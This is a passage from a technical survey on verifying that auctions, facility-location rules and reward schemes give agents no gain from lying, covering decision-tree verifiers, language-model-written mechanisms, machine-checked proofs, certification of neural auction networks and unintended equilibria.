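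4. Split the problem into four cases, according to whether the facility is to the left or right of k before and after the lie. Within each case, distance is a linear formula.
5. Solve a linear program for each case. Any solution is a profitable lie. If no agent and pair of leaves yields a solution, the mechanism is strategy-proof.

Requiring a gain of at least 1 doesn't miss any profitable lies, because the tree contains only comparisons and weighted averages. Multiplying every location by 100 turns a gain of 0.01 into a gain of 1 and leaves every comparison unchanged. For the same reason, the verifier can replace "greater than" with "greater by at least 1". A rule that contains fixed amounts, such as a reserve price, doesn't scale like this. The solver can instead maximize the margin by which the gain exceeds zero and all the strict inequalities hold. A positive margin means that a profitable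 lie exists.

The average of three reports is a tree with one leaf and no comparisons, so the verifier has only 12 programs to solve. In one solution, the agents are at 0, 0 and 3. If all three report honestly, the facility goes at 1, which is 2 away from the agent at 3. If that agent reports 6 instead, the facility moves to 2 and the distance falls to 1.

The median of three reports needs a tree with six leaves, which gives 3 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 432 programs. None has a solution. Take the leaf for x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, where the facility goes to x₂ and agent 1 is to its right. Suppose agent 1 instead reports some x₁′ between the other two, so that the facility goes to x₁′. The gain is

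$$(x_1-x_2)-(x_1-x_1')=x_1'-x_2,$$

which would have to be at least 1. But the new leaf requires x₁′ to be less than x₂, so no such lie exists.

The method also works for schemes without reports if an agent's payoff on each branch is linear in the unknowns. Suppose a scheme pays each agent 4 if both spend at least ten minutes checking, and each minute an agent spends reduces that agent's payoff by c. If the verifier knows c, it can use a linear program to search for a profitable change in the number of minutes. A linear program is not enough when c is also unknown, because the payoff then includes the product of c and the number of minutes.

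### The price of a tree small enough to check

The number of programs grows with the square of the number of leaves, so the verifier runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that any verifier must read the whole tree. They start with a tree that places the facility at agent 1's report at every leaf, which is strategy-proof. Changing the formula at one leaf to the average of the reports makes the rule manipulable, but a verifier that skips that leaf gives the same answer for both trees. A scheme from an untrusted designer may have one bad branch among thousands, and tests on random reports may never reach it.

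The median minimizes the total distance and is strategy-proof, so requiring truthfulness alone does not increase that distance. Requiring a tree small enough to check does increase it, because finding the median of n reports takes at least (n − 1)/2 comparisons on every path, which gives the tree exponentially many leaves. A tree of polynomial size has a path with only about log n comparisons. On that path, the mechanism uses the reports of only about log n agents, and all the others could be far from the facility. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that every strategy-proof deterministic tree of polynomial size can exceed the smallest possible total distance by a factor of order n/log n. They also construct a tree, with size of order n⁶, that never exceeds it by more than a factor of that order.

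Randomization removes nearly all of this loss. Placing the facility at the report of a randomly chosen agent already keeps the expected total distance to at most 2 − 2/n times the optimum. For any small ε > 0, a randomized tree of polynomial size comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum. Randomized trees can be small because a rule can pick a small group of agents at random and use the median of their reports, so the tree only needs to compute the median for that group.

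These randomized rules are *universally truthful*, meaning that no agent could gain by lying even if it knew the outcome of the random draw. The verifier can therefore check each deterministic tree separately. A weaker requirement, that lying not help on average, allows better results for some goals. If the goal is to minimize the longest distance any agent has to travel, universally truthful rules cannot guarantee better than twice the optimum, while a known rule that is truthful on average achieves 1.5 times the optimum. Brânzei and Procaccia don't know an efficient way to verify the weaker property and suspect that none exists. The verifier would have to consider every combination of one leaf from each tree, whereas with an explicit table it could compute the average as a simple sum.

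### Repairing what a language model writes

Language models can write facility-location rules as code. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model propose Python functions that place one or more facilities, and keep the functions with the lowest scores. The score is the average distance, plus a penalty of 1 if the largest gain from lying in a sample exceeds a threshold. Since no distance exceeds 1, a function cannot make up for the penalty by reducing distances. But the sample contains finitely many reports and lies, and the researchers note that a function can pass with a threshold of zero and still not be strategy-proof.

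When such code places one facility and only compares and averages reports, a verifier can convert it to a tree. Sorting five reports produces up to 120 leaves, so the verifier must solve up to 288,000 small linear programs, which is manageable.

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025), the language model writes only part of the mechanism, and hand-written code then makes the whole strategy-proof, so truthfulness doesn't depend on samples. For single-item auctions, this code uses Myerson's 1981 characterization. A deterministic allocation rule can belong to a strategy-proof auction exactly when it is *monotone*, meaning that a winner who raises their bid still wins if the other bids stay the same. If losers pay nothing, the winner must pay the *critical price*, the lowest bid that would have won. As in a second-price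 auction, this price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid.

The model's function takes all the bids, which lie between 0 and 1, and picks one winner or nobody. If it picks a winner, the fixing code sets that bidder's bid to 1 and lowers it in steps of 0.00001 until the function stops choosing them. The bid at that point becomes the price. If the winner's original bid was higher than the price, they get the item and pay that price. Otherwise, nobody gets the item.

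Suppose that for some rival bid the function chooses bidder 1 when bidder 1 bids from 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.7 and above. If bidder 1 values the item at 0.6, an honest bid loses but a bid of 0.4 wins. The fix sets the price at 0.7, so bids between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer win and bidder 1 gains nothing by underbidding. The seller loses those sales. Liu and colleagues measure revenue after the fix, so the search favours functions that need little repair.

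The search runs in FunSearch, a system that repeatedly shows the model earlier functions and prompts it for a new one. One test used two bidders with independent values, a case where the optimal auction was already known. GPT-3.5-Turbo found Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds, while GPT-4o and several other stronger models produced it within two rounds and, when asked, explained it with Myerson's theory. Liu and colleagues point out that such recall would be of little use on an unsolved problem.

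In two further tests, DeepSeek-V3 wrote code for settings where it could not simply recall an optimal answer. In the first, two bidders with correlated values compete for one item, and the score is the seller's average revenue. In the second, four bidders each want one of two identical units, and their values are uniform between 0 and 1. The VCG mechanism collects 0.8 on average here, and the model writes a function to refund as much of this money as possible without ever refunding more than was collected.

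| Method | Average revenue | Average refund |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand-designed rule | 0.3857 | 0.4935 |
| Code from the language model | 0.3857 | 0.5838 |
| Code written to imitate a neural network | 0.3857 | 0.5917 |
| The neural network itself | 0.3878 | 0.6254 |

The language model matched the established auction and returned about 73% of the VCG payments, compared with about 62% for the earlier refund rule. The neural network scored higher in both settings. Its small lead in revenue may not be a real advantage, because its training penalizes gains from deviating but doesn't guarantee that they are zero.

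The refund setting also shows how a fix can create a new incentive to lie. Each bidder's refund depends only on the other bids, so nobody can raise their own by lying. If the planned refunds add up to more than the money collected, the fixing code cuts them. But the cut depends on everyone's bids, so a bidder might reduce it by lying. Liu and colleagues therefore deduct from each bidder's refund the largest cut that any bid from that bidder could have caused. This amount depends only on the other bids, so the refund rule remains strategy-proof.

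### What the repair depends on

A verifier who accepts a repaired mechanism has to trust the code that repaired it, though not the language model. The search for the critical price tests a finite grid of bids. Suppose the model's function sells to bidder 1 at every bid above 0.3, except those between 0.800001 and 0.800009. The search steps over this gap and sets the price at 0.3. A bidder whose value falls in the gap gets nothing by bidding honestly and gains about 0.5 by bidding slightly more. A finer grid makes such values rarer but doesn't reduce the gain. The fix also fails if the function draws random numbers or remembers earlier calls, since it might then behave differently during the sale than it did during the search.

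The mechanism must also satisfy the conditions of the characterization. Myerson's theorem covers bidders who act alone and care only about their value minus their payment. It implies that if losers pay nothing, two auctions with the same allocation rule charge the same prices. Yet Liu and colleagues report that one evolved function allocates exactly like an auction with a reserve price of 0.5 but has different payments after the fix. Either the two programs differ at some of the bids the fix tests, perhaps at ties, or one of the payment calculations is wrong. A verifier should find out which before accepting either program.

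The simulated distribution of values affects only the score, not whether honest bidding is best.

Reward designers can use the same approach when they know the payoffs. For the checking bonus, the smallest value that makes mutual checking an equilibrium under the assumed payoffs is 2, so a fixing step could raise any lower bonus that a model proposes to 2. Myerson's theorem has no counterpart for rewards in general, though reward shaping that preserves equilibria plays a similar role in environments with many steps.

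### Proofs that a computer checks

A designer can supply a formal proof for a mechanism that does not fit a decision tree or a known characterization. The proof consists of steps small enough for a program to check, so a verifier can rerun the check without understanding the argument.

Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, explain to economists how the choice of logic limits what a computer can do unaided. Propositional logic can describe only a fixed, finite set of facts, such as which of three bidders wins, but a program can always decide whether a statement in it holds. First-order logic can express "every losing bidder pays nothing" for any number of bidders. A program can then find a proof if one exists, but may search forever if none does. Higher-order logic can also express statements about functions, such as bidding strategies. No automatic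 procedure can settle every such statement, so a person usually has to supply the proof, as Kerber and colleagues do for the second-price auction.

Some proofs combine the two approaches. Tang and Lin used a program to check Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, for two voters and three options. They then extended it to all larger cases with a manual proof by induction. A verifier who has tested every row of a small mechanism could look for a similar argument for larger ones.

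*Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) automated much of the work of proving truthfulness by treating it as a comparison between two runs of the same program, which computes an agent's payoff. The agent's true type is the same in both runs, but its report is honest in the first and arbitrary in the second. The programmer annotates the program with these conditions and the claim that the payoff in the first run is at least as high as in the second. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder faces the same price in both runs, so it cannot do worse by reporting honestly.

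Barthe and colleagues applied the method to a much harder mechanism, which turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a Bayesian incentive compatible one. For each agent, it draws random types from the known distribution and uses VCG to match the agent with one of them. It then passes the matched type to the algorithm in place of the agent's report. Automatic solvers proved all but three of the required statements, and the researchers proved two of the remaining three in the proof assistant Coq.

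Proving the last statement, that the substituted types follow the same distribution as the true ones, required EasyCrypt, a tool for proving that two programs are equivalent. The researchers rewrote the program in stages, until all it did was draw one type from the distribution. As an intermediate step, they produced the first formal proof that VCG is truthful.

Their proof takes some basic mathematical facts about expected values as axioms, and it concerns an idealized program that computes certain expected values exactly. Practical code would usually have to estimate them. Earlier work by Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat, which Barthe and colleagues describe, produced executable code but proved nothing about incentives. That team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a VCG auction never charges negative prices and never sells an item twice, then generated the code from the verified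 definitions. A buyer of a verified auction would want the same code to have both these guarantees and a proof about incentives.

Barthe and colleagues hoped that such proofs would also persuade participants to be honest. They cite a matching system for psychology students in Israel, in which nearly 20% of applicants clearly misreported their preferences even though reporting them truthfully was the best strategy. A proof does not influence an agent that learns by trial and error, so a proof about a reward scheme matters only to the people deciding whether to use the scheme.

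In model checking, a program explores every state of a finite system and decides whether a formula holds, so the designer doesn't have to write a proof. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) describes mechanisms as systems of states and random transitions. It uses Probabilistic Strategy Logic, whose formulas can express what agents can achieve, such as that no change of strategy raises an agent's expected payoff, or that no agent would rather stay out. In one of its examples, the d'AGVA mechanism, honesty is best on average, but some agents would do better not to take part. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) develops a related logic for auctions in which sellers pay buyers to invite their friends.

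Model checking suits games with many rounds, which are common in reinforcement learning, but it has severe limits. Mittelmann and colleagues give complexity bounds but no running times. The memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the system and triply exponentially with the length of the formula. These bounds assume that each agent's strategy depends only on the current state. If agents can remember the full history of play, the problem is undecidable. The method's guarantees therefore don't cover agents with memory, such as a language model that keeps earlier rounds in its context, unless the system's states record everything the agents remember.

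### When language models write the proofs

In 2016 the main burden of a formal proof was the expert labour of writing it, which language models have since sharply reduced. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler while people gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result.

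Economists and computer scientists now use models in the same way for the proof language Lean. Two Lean libraries named EconCSLib appeared in mid-2026. *EconCSLib* by Bei, Ma and colleagues has over 40,000 lines and includes proofs about second-price auctions, VCG and Myerson's optimal auction. Human experts check that its definitions mean what economists intend. Models wrote all 986,391 lines of *EconCSLib* by Garg, which fully formalizes 20 research papers and partly formalizes four more. At standard prices, using models for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

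Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a person intended. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI systems write proofs. Garg's experience supports this, since most errors arose in translating a paper's statements into Lean. Sometimes the model assumed what it was supposed to prove. To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and a second model compares the result with the original. Garg warns that the second model may repeat the first's mistakes, and people have checked few of the translations.

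Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured the problem in ordinary software. They gave 500 real programming issues to Claude Opus 4.8 and compared its patches with formally verified solutions. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong. The model resolved 85.0% of the issues without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one, and roughly half of those specifications failed an audit. Most of the faulty ones constrained only part of the required behaviour.

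Truthfulness is easier to specify than most software because it is a single inequality that stays the same from one auction to the next. But an incomplete specification can still accept an auction that rewards lying. If the inequality covers only bids above a bidder's true value, it accepts a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. Overbidding never helps in that auction, but underbidding can. Ma and colleagues tested each specification by requiring it to reject the original faulty code and most of the variants made by introducing one small change into the correct code. A specification of truthfulness should likewise reject the first-price auction and the average rule for facilities, and accept the second-price auction and the median rule.

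A verifier also has to check that the proof applies to the code that runs. Ma and colleagues write that no formal guarantee can establish this for their Python programs, so they compared the verified version with the Python version on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Some of the mathematics may also remain unchecked. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), on auctions for advertisers with budgets, comes with Lean proofs of every theorem in its main technical sections. It also lists what Lean did not check, including the convergence of a standard optimization method that one of its algorithms uses. A designer who submits a proof should provide such a list.

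The agents' payoffs are usually the hardest thing to specify when verifying a reward program. A proof about deviation gains needs a formal model of the environment as well as the reward code. Without such a model, it is still possible to prove that the reward never exceeds some limit, or that the program ignores an agent's own claim of success. Even a simple model may be wrong. A proof that mutual checking is an equilibrium with a bonus of 4 remains valid for the model, but if effort makes checking worth −4 to real agents instead of the assumed −1, each can gain 1 by skipping.

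## Bounding the gain from deviating in neural mechanisms

A neural network can serve as the mechanism, taking in bids and putting out allocations and payments. Economists know the best way to sell one item but have made little progress on selling several, where trained networks can earn more than auctions designed by hand. However, the network's behaviour depends on thousands of weights, so a verifier cannot check it branch by branch like a decision tree.

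### How RegretNet learns

The standard design is RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes each bidder's reported value for each item as input and assumes a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. One part of the network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. A softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the network never sells an item twice. Another part outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what they expect to receive. Honest bidders therefore never expect to lose by taking part.

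This structure doesn't make the auction truthful. Training has to reduce the deviation gain, which papers on learned auctions call "regret":

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v)=\max_{b_i}\,u_i(b_i,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i}).$$

Here v is a profile of true values and b_i is any bid that bidder i could make. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a batch of value profiles.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for a profitable lie for each bidder by *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly moves the bid in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff fastest. The payoff added by the final bid is the estimated gain $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i$.
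3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss
$$-\sum_i p_i+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i\Big)^2,$$
where p_i is bidder i's payment.
4. Every few batches, raise each λ_i by ρ times the estimated gain.

This loss is called an augmented Lagrangian, and its penalty keeps growing for as long as the search finds gains from lying. With a small fixed penalty, training could produce an auction that rewards lying if it raised enough revenue. The growing penalty instead pushes the network towards an auction in which the search finds no gains, though bidders may still be able to gain by lying in ways the search misses.

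### Why the search gives only a lower bound

A bidder could actually use any lie that the search finds, so the true gain is at least as large as the estimate. It may be much larger, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Suppose a bidder gains slightly by lowering a bid from 0.60 to 0.58, loses by going a little lower, and gains a lot by bidding below 0.20. A search that starts at 0.60 stops at 0.58. More starting points help, but with ten items and 1,000 possible values for each, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible bids, too many to check.

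*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested RegretNet and two later networks with a stronger search. The table shows average results for three bidders and ten items, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Network | Revenue | Gain under original search | Gain under stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
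| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's original test used 1,000 starting points per profile, while RegretFormer's used one. RegretFormer's higher revenue probably comes from violations that its test missed, since revenue is calculated assuming honest bids.

No single set of search settings found the largest gain for every network. ALGnet's settings, which use smaller steps, found a gain of 0.144 in RegretFormer, while RegretNet's settings, which use more compute, found only 0.011. On RegretNet itself, ALGnet's settings found a quarter of the known gain. A verifier should run several different searches and keep the largest result.

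The stronger search first finds the best lie about each item separately, which takes time proportional to the number of items. The largest gain from these single-item lies is itself a useful check. For ALGnet it was 0.0022, more than the 0.0016 that the original search reported for lies about all ten items together. The stronger search then runs gradient ascent from these lies and their combination. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to reach a figure that otherwise required 217 hours. In small auctions, the results closely matched an exhaustive search of a fine grid. In large ones, You and colleagues could compare the results only with another gradient search, so these figures are still lower bounds.

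### Solving for the best lie

An upper bound requires a method that rules out every other bid. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, obtained one by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This works because most units in such a network are ReLUs, which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output x satisfies

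$$x\ge 0,\quad x\ge z,\quad x\le u\,\delta,\quad x\le z-l(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

When δ = 1, these inequalities force x = z, and when δ = 0, they force x = 0. With every δ fixed, this part of the network is linear. The solver searches over the settings of δ and discards groups of them once it can prove that none allows a better lie than the best found so far.

Softmax doesn't fit this scheme because it uses exponentials. The researchers replaced it with *sparsemax*, which picks the list of probabilities closest to the raw scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while scores of 1.5 and 0.1 become 1 and 0. The conditions that define the closest list are linear, except that one quantity in certain pairs must be zero, which solvers can handle by branching.

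Payments cause another difficulty because RegretNet computes them by multiplying the bid, the allocation and the payment fraction, all of which change as the solver varies the bid. One solution is to use a slower solver that accepts products of unknowns, and the other is to have the network output payments directly and penalize overcharging in training. Networks trained the second way overcharged honest bidders in about 5% of sampled profiles, by at most 0.0083.

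The table gives average gains for the first bidder. "Stabilized" means that training encouraged each ReLU to be always on or always off, which removes a binary choice from the solver's problem.

| Auction | Protection against overcharging | Stabilized | Searched gain | Certified gain | Ratio | Seconds per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | No | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.73 | 25.6 |
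| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | Yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Learned | Yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | No | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.64 | 13.9 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Learned | Yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 5.5 |

The average gain found by the search was thus between 53% and 84% of the certified average, even with 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. The two averages come from different random profiles, 3,000 for the search and 1,000 for the certificates, but chance cannot explain the gap because, for the network with gains of 0.009 and 0.014, the difference is about nine times its standard error.

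Each certificate covers every possible lie by one bidder, but only at one profile of true values. Averaging 1,000 certificates leaves every other profile without a proven bound. If none of the 1,000 had exceeded a limit fixed in advance, the sampling formula that Vorobeychik and Reeves use would give 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of profiles exceed it, but it would not bound the gain in those profiles. But a few sampled profiles had gains of about 0.1, many times the average. Curry and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that much larger violations may exist for a tiny share of types.

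A bidder's best lie can be far from its true values even when it gains little from lying. This was often the case in the one-bidder auction with a certified average gain of 0.004, where no sampled profile had a gain above 0.014. A seller who forecasts revenue by assuming honest bids could therefore be badly wrong. Revenue can also reveal violations when theory gives the most a truthful auction can earn. For the one-bidder auctions that maximum is 0.55, and all three networks earned at least 0.568, so each must sometimes reward lying.

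### What has scaled since 2020

The 2020 method slowed mainly as the number of items grew. With three bidders, the average time per profile rose from 5 seconds for two items to 72 seconds for three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still describes certification as a tool for restricted settings. *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) avoids the limits on network size by accepting some uncertainty. Its bound on the largest gain at test time holds with high probability and applies to virtually any auction network.

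Certification has advanced furthest for single-item auctions. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) certifies networks over all value profiles at once. This works because a deterministic single-item auction is strategy-proof if its allocation rule is monotone and it charges critical prices. A solver treats every bid as unknown and searches for a case where bidder i wins but would lose to bidder j after raising the bid. With n bidders, n² of these searches cover all the cases. If none finds a violation, the auction is strategy-proof for every value profile, up to the solver's numerical precision.

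If the solver finds violations, the designer can add them to the training data or retrain from a new random start. As a last resort, another program runs during the sale and raises the winner's price to the highest bid at which they would have lost. This program works on continuous bids and cannot skip a narrow gap, unlike the step-by-step price search in Liu and colleagues' language-model system.

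These networks have only two hidden layers of 20 units, but they came within 0.26% of an upper bound on revenue for two bidders and 0.87% for five, on average across ten or more distributions in each case. Guo and colleagues also built a strategy-proof version of RegretNet by discarding its payments and certifying its allocation rule. For five bidders, each certification took between 21 and 100 minutes. The resulting auctions fell 2.8% short of the bound, compared with 2.4% for a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price.

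The method doesn't extend directly to auctions of several items, where truthfulness no longer depends only on whether each bidder's allocation rises with one number. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) instead examines how features inside a trained network affect allocations, payments and incentives. This analysis may explain a violation, but it doesn't bound the gain from deviating.

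The 2020 method could also certify a small neural reward. Suppose a network sets the checking bonus from the number of minutes each agent spends, and each minute reduces the agent's payoff by a known amount. For any fixed number of minutes spent by the partner, the solver can find how many minutes the agent should spend to maximize its payoff. In an environment with many steps, the program would also have to encode how every action changes the later states, so it would quickly become too large.

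### Menus that are truthful by construction

A designer can use a network's structure to make lies useless, rather than penalizing them. RochetNet, which comes from the same work as RegretNet, does this for a single bidder. Its weights define a menu of bundles and prices, plus the option of taking nothing and paying nothing. The auction picks the best option for the bidder according to their reported values, so an honest report gets them the option they like best and no lie can improve on it. Training changes only the menu, so this is true of any menu it produces.

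With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on their own, so two bidders might choose the same item. Scaling back their shares would make the allocation feasible, but it would again give bidders a way to gain by lying, because bidder 1's report affects bidder 2's menu, which affects what bidder 2 chooses and therefore how much the auction takes back from bidder 1.

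*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) prevents overselling by changing prices before any bids arrive. Training penalizes menus that lead to overselling, which leaves only a few conflicts. A series of mixed-integer programs then goes through a grid of possible bidder values and raises prices until each bidder prefers an option compatible with the others' choices. When the auction runs, it applies the price changes from the nearest grid point.

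Values between grid points need a safety margin. If the grid spacing is ε, every true value is within ε/2 of a grid point. The network's Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast its outputs can change with its inputs, bound how much each option's appeal can change over that distance. If the best option at a grid point leads every other by at least twice this amount, it remains the best for all values within ε/2 of that point.

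The printed proof appears to make this margin too small for bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. It allows for a change of only ε/2 in a bundle's value, but the value of a bundle of m items can change by mε/2. With a spacing of 0.01 and three items, the full bundle can gain 0.015 relative to buying nothing, while the margin includes only 0.01 for changes in the bidder's own values. A verifier should multiply that term by m. Too small a margin could let the auction oversell an item, but it wouldn't give bidders a reason to lie, because their menus don't depend on their own bids.

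The repair is practical only because training already makes the menus fit together at most grid points. For two bidders and two items, the basic method requires 10,000 programs that take an average of 9,771 seconds each, or about three years in total. Wang and colleagues skip the points where the menus already fit, which leaves 3,527 programs. Keeping most of the bidders' original choices cuts the average time to 629 seconds. Also ignoring options priced above their value to the bidder, and using a coarser grid where the network's outputs change slowly, cuts it to about one second. The grid still grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items.

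Their results table lists revenue of 0.878 for this auction, although the text gives 0.898. The best affine maximizer they tested earned 0.863, and selling each item separately earned 0.833. They report 0.908 for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, but neither is exactly truthful, and RegretFormer's revenue is unreliable for the reason above. When You and colleagues retested RegretNet in the same setting, it earned 0.878. Exact truthfulness may therefore reduce revenue little or not at all here. With two bidders and five items, GemNet earned 2.31, about 5% less than the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer.

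### Converting a small gain into none

A designer can also convert an approximately truthful mechanism into an exactly truthful one. For one bidder, the designer lists every pair of outcome x and payment p that the network produces for any report, reduces each payment by a fraction δ, and lets the bidder choose from the list. The new mechanism is exactly truthful because it is a menu.

Suppose an honest report used to give the bidder (x, p), the deviation gain was at most ε, and the bidder now prefers (x′, p′). Then

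$$v(x')-(1-\delta)p'\ \ge\ v(x)-(1-\delta)p,\qquad v(x')-p'\ \le\ v(x)-p+\varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives p′ ≥ p − ε/δ. The discount makes expensive options relatively more attractive, which limits how far the bidder will move towards cheaper ones. The seller therefore collects at least (1 − δ)(p − ε/δ), and the same bound holds on average over types.

For the one-bidder network with revenue of 0.569 and an average certified gain of 0.004, the best choice of δ is about 8%, which guarantees revenue of about 0.48. That is less than the 0.50 from selling the two items separately, though the actual revenue may be higher. The RegretNet that You and colleagues retested earned 0.553 with a gain of 0.00023. If their search found the true gain, the guaranteed revenue is about 0.53.

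This discount doesn't work with several bidders, because their new choices may conflict. Known methods achieve only Bayesian incentive compatibility. One of them, by Daskalakis and Weinberg, replaces each reported type with a matched stand-in before running the original mechanism. The mechanism that Barthe and colleagues verified does the same. As with one bidder, the seller loses a share of revenue plus a fixed amount, and welfare can also fall.

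A later method by Conitzer and others preserves welfare and loses a small, bounded amount of revenue. It applies to RegretNet when types are independent and uniform. In 2024 Wang and colleagues knew of no method that converts RegretNet's low average gain from deviating into full strategy-proofness.

### When agents are not expected to be honest

Many real auctions, including first-price auctions, are not truthful, so a verifier has to check whether a given set of bidding strategies is close to an equilibrium. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, do this with samples of types and bids. They try every alternative bid on a finite grid, average its payoff over the other bidders' sampled bids, and take the largest improvement. They then bound the error from the finite sample and grid.

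Checking only the bids on a grid can miss a large gain because payoffs jump when a bid passes a rival's. Suppose a rival always bids 0.50, the grid contains 0.4 and 0.6, and the bidder values the item at 0.55. Bidding 0.51 would earn 0.04, but 0.4 loses and 0.6 wins at a loss, so the grid contains no profitable deviation. The method therefore requires that any small region of bids contain only a few jumps. This holds if types have a bounded probability density and bids change neither too slowly nor too quickly with type. Agents that favour round numbers would violate the condition.

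For independent types in a first-price auction, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. If types are correlated, an agent's own type carries information about the others, so Pieroth and Sandholm group similar types and add a term to the bound for how much the others' distributions differ within a group. For correlated types, they bound only the average gain over an agent's types, not the gain for each type.

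The size of the grid is the larger obstacle. With a spacing of 0.01, the grid has about 100 points for a bid on one item and 10¹⁰ for bids on five. If there are three items and bidders can bid on every combination of them, a bid has seven numbers and the grid has 10¹⁴ points. The bounds also assume that the strategies were fixed before the samples were drawn. If a designer tuned its scheme on the same samples, the bound must hold for all its candidates at once.

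Auctions with several rounds add another problem, because early bids reveal information that affects later bids. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023) replace a check over infinitely many types and histories with a finite one. They divide the types into cells and consider strategies in which a bidder makes the same bid for every type in a cell, so bidders can form only finitely many beliefs about each other. They prove that the gain from deviating over the whole auction is at most the sum of the gains from deviating in each round, along the worst sequence of beliefs.

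Within a cell, the payoff from the current bid is a linear function of the type. The best achievable payoff is convex, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The gain from deviating is the best achievable payoff minus the current one, so it is largest at a corner of the cell. For a cell of values from 0.50 to 0.51, the verifier needs to compute the best deviation only at 0.50 and 0.51. A cell has 2ᵈ corners when a type consists of d numbers, and the number of cells also grows exponentially with d.

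In a two-round auction with no known analytical solution, the procedure gave a bound of 0.000147. By the theorem, this would be a proven upper bound if the best deviation at each corner were known exactly. Thoma and colleagues estimate that deviation by local search and random sampling, so the bound is also an estimate. In their tests on auctions with known equilibria, runs took between 3 and 176 hours of processor time. To keep the number of beliefs manageable, they also forced bids to move in one direction as values rise, but a learning agent's bids need not follow this pattern.

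## Ruling out unintended equilibria

A deviation check covers only one pattern of behaviour, so a scheme can pass with a gain from deviating of exactly zero and still have other equilibria that nobody examined.

The second-price auction is strategy-proof, yet it has equilibria in which bidders lie. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 3. The one with the lowest value bids 100 and the other two bid 0. The lowest-value bidder wins and pays 0, whereas with honest bids the bidder who values the item at 10 would win and pay 7. Nobody gains by deviating, because the winner already gets the item for free and the others could win only by bidding above 100 and paying 100.

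This can happen because honest bidding is only *weakly* dominant in the auction, meaning it is never worse than another bid but is no better against some rival bids. If bidders never bid above their own values, this equilibrium disappears, because the first bidder could then win for at most 7. But another remains, in which the first bidder bids 10 and the others bid 0. The bidder who values the item most still gets it, but the seller earns nothing.

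### The checking bonus has three equilibria

The bonus of 4 for mutual checking has the same weakness. An agent earns 3 if both check, −1 if it checks alone, and 1 if it skips. When both skip, an agent that switches to checking lowers its payoff from 1 to −1, so mutual skipping is also an equilibrium.

There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which the agents choose at random. If an agent's partner checks with probability p, checking earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average, which equals the payoff from skipping when p = 1/2. So if each agent checks with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and the probability that both check is only 1/4. A verifier who measures the deviation gain will find zero at all three equilibria.

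A larger bonus doesn't remove the unintended equilibria, because the payoff from checking alone stays at −1. With a bonus of b, checking is worthwhile only if the partner checks with probability at least 2/b. That threshold is 95% for a bonus of 2.1, 50% for 4 and 20% for 10. Mutual skipping becomes easier to disrupt as the bonus grows, but it remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is.

### Weak and strong implementation

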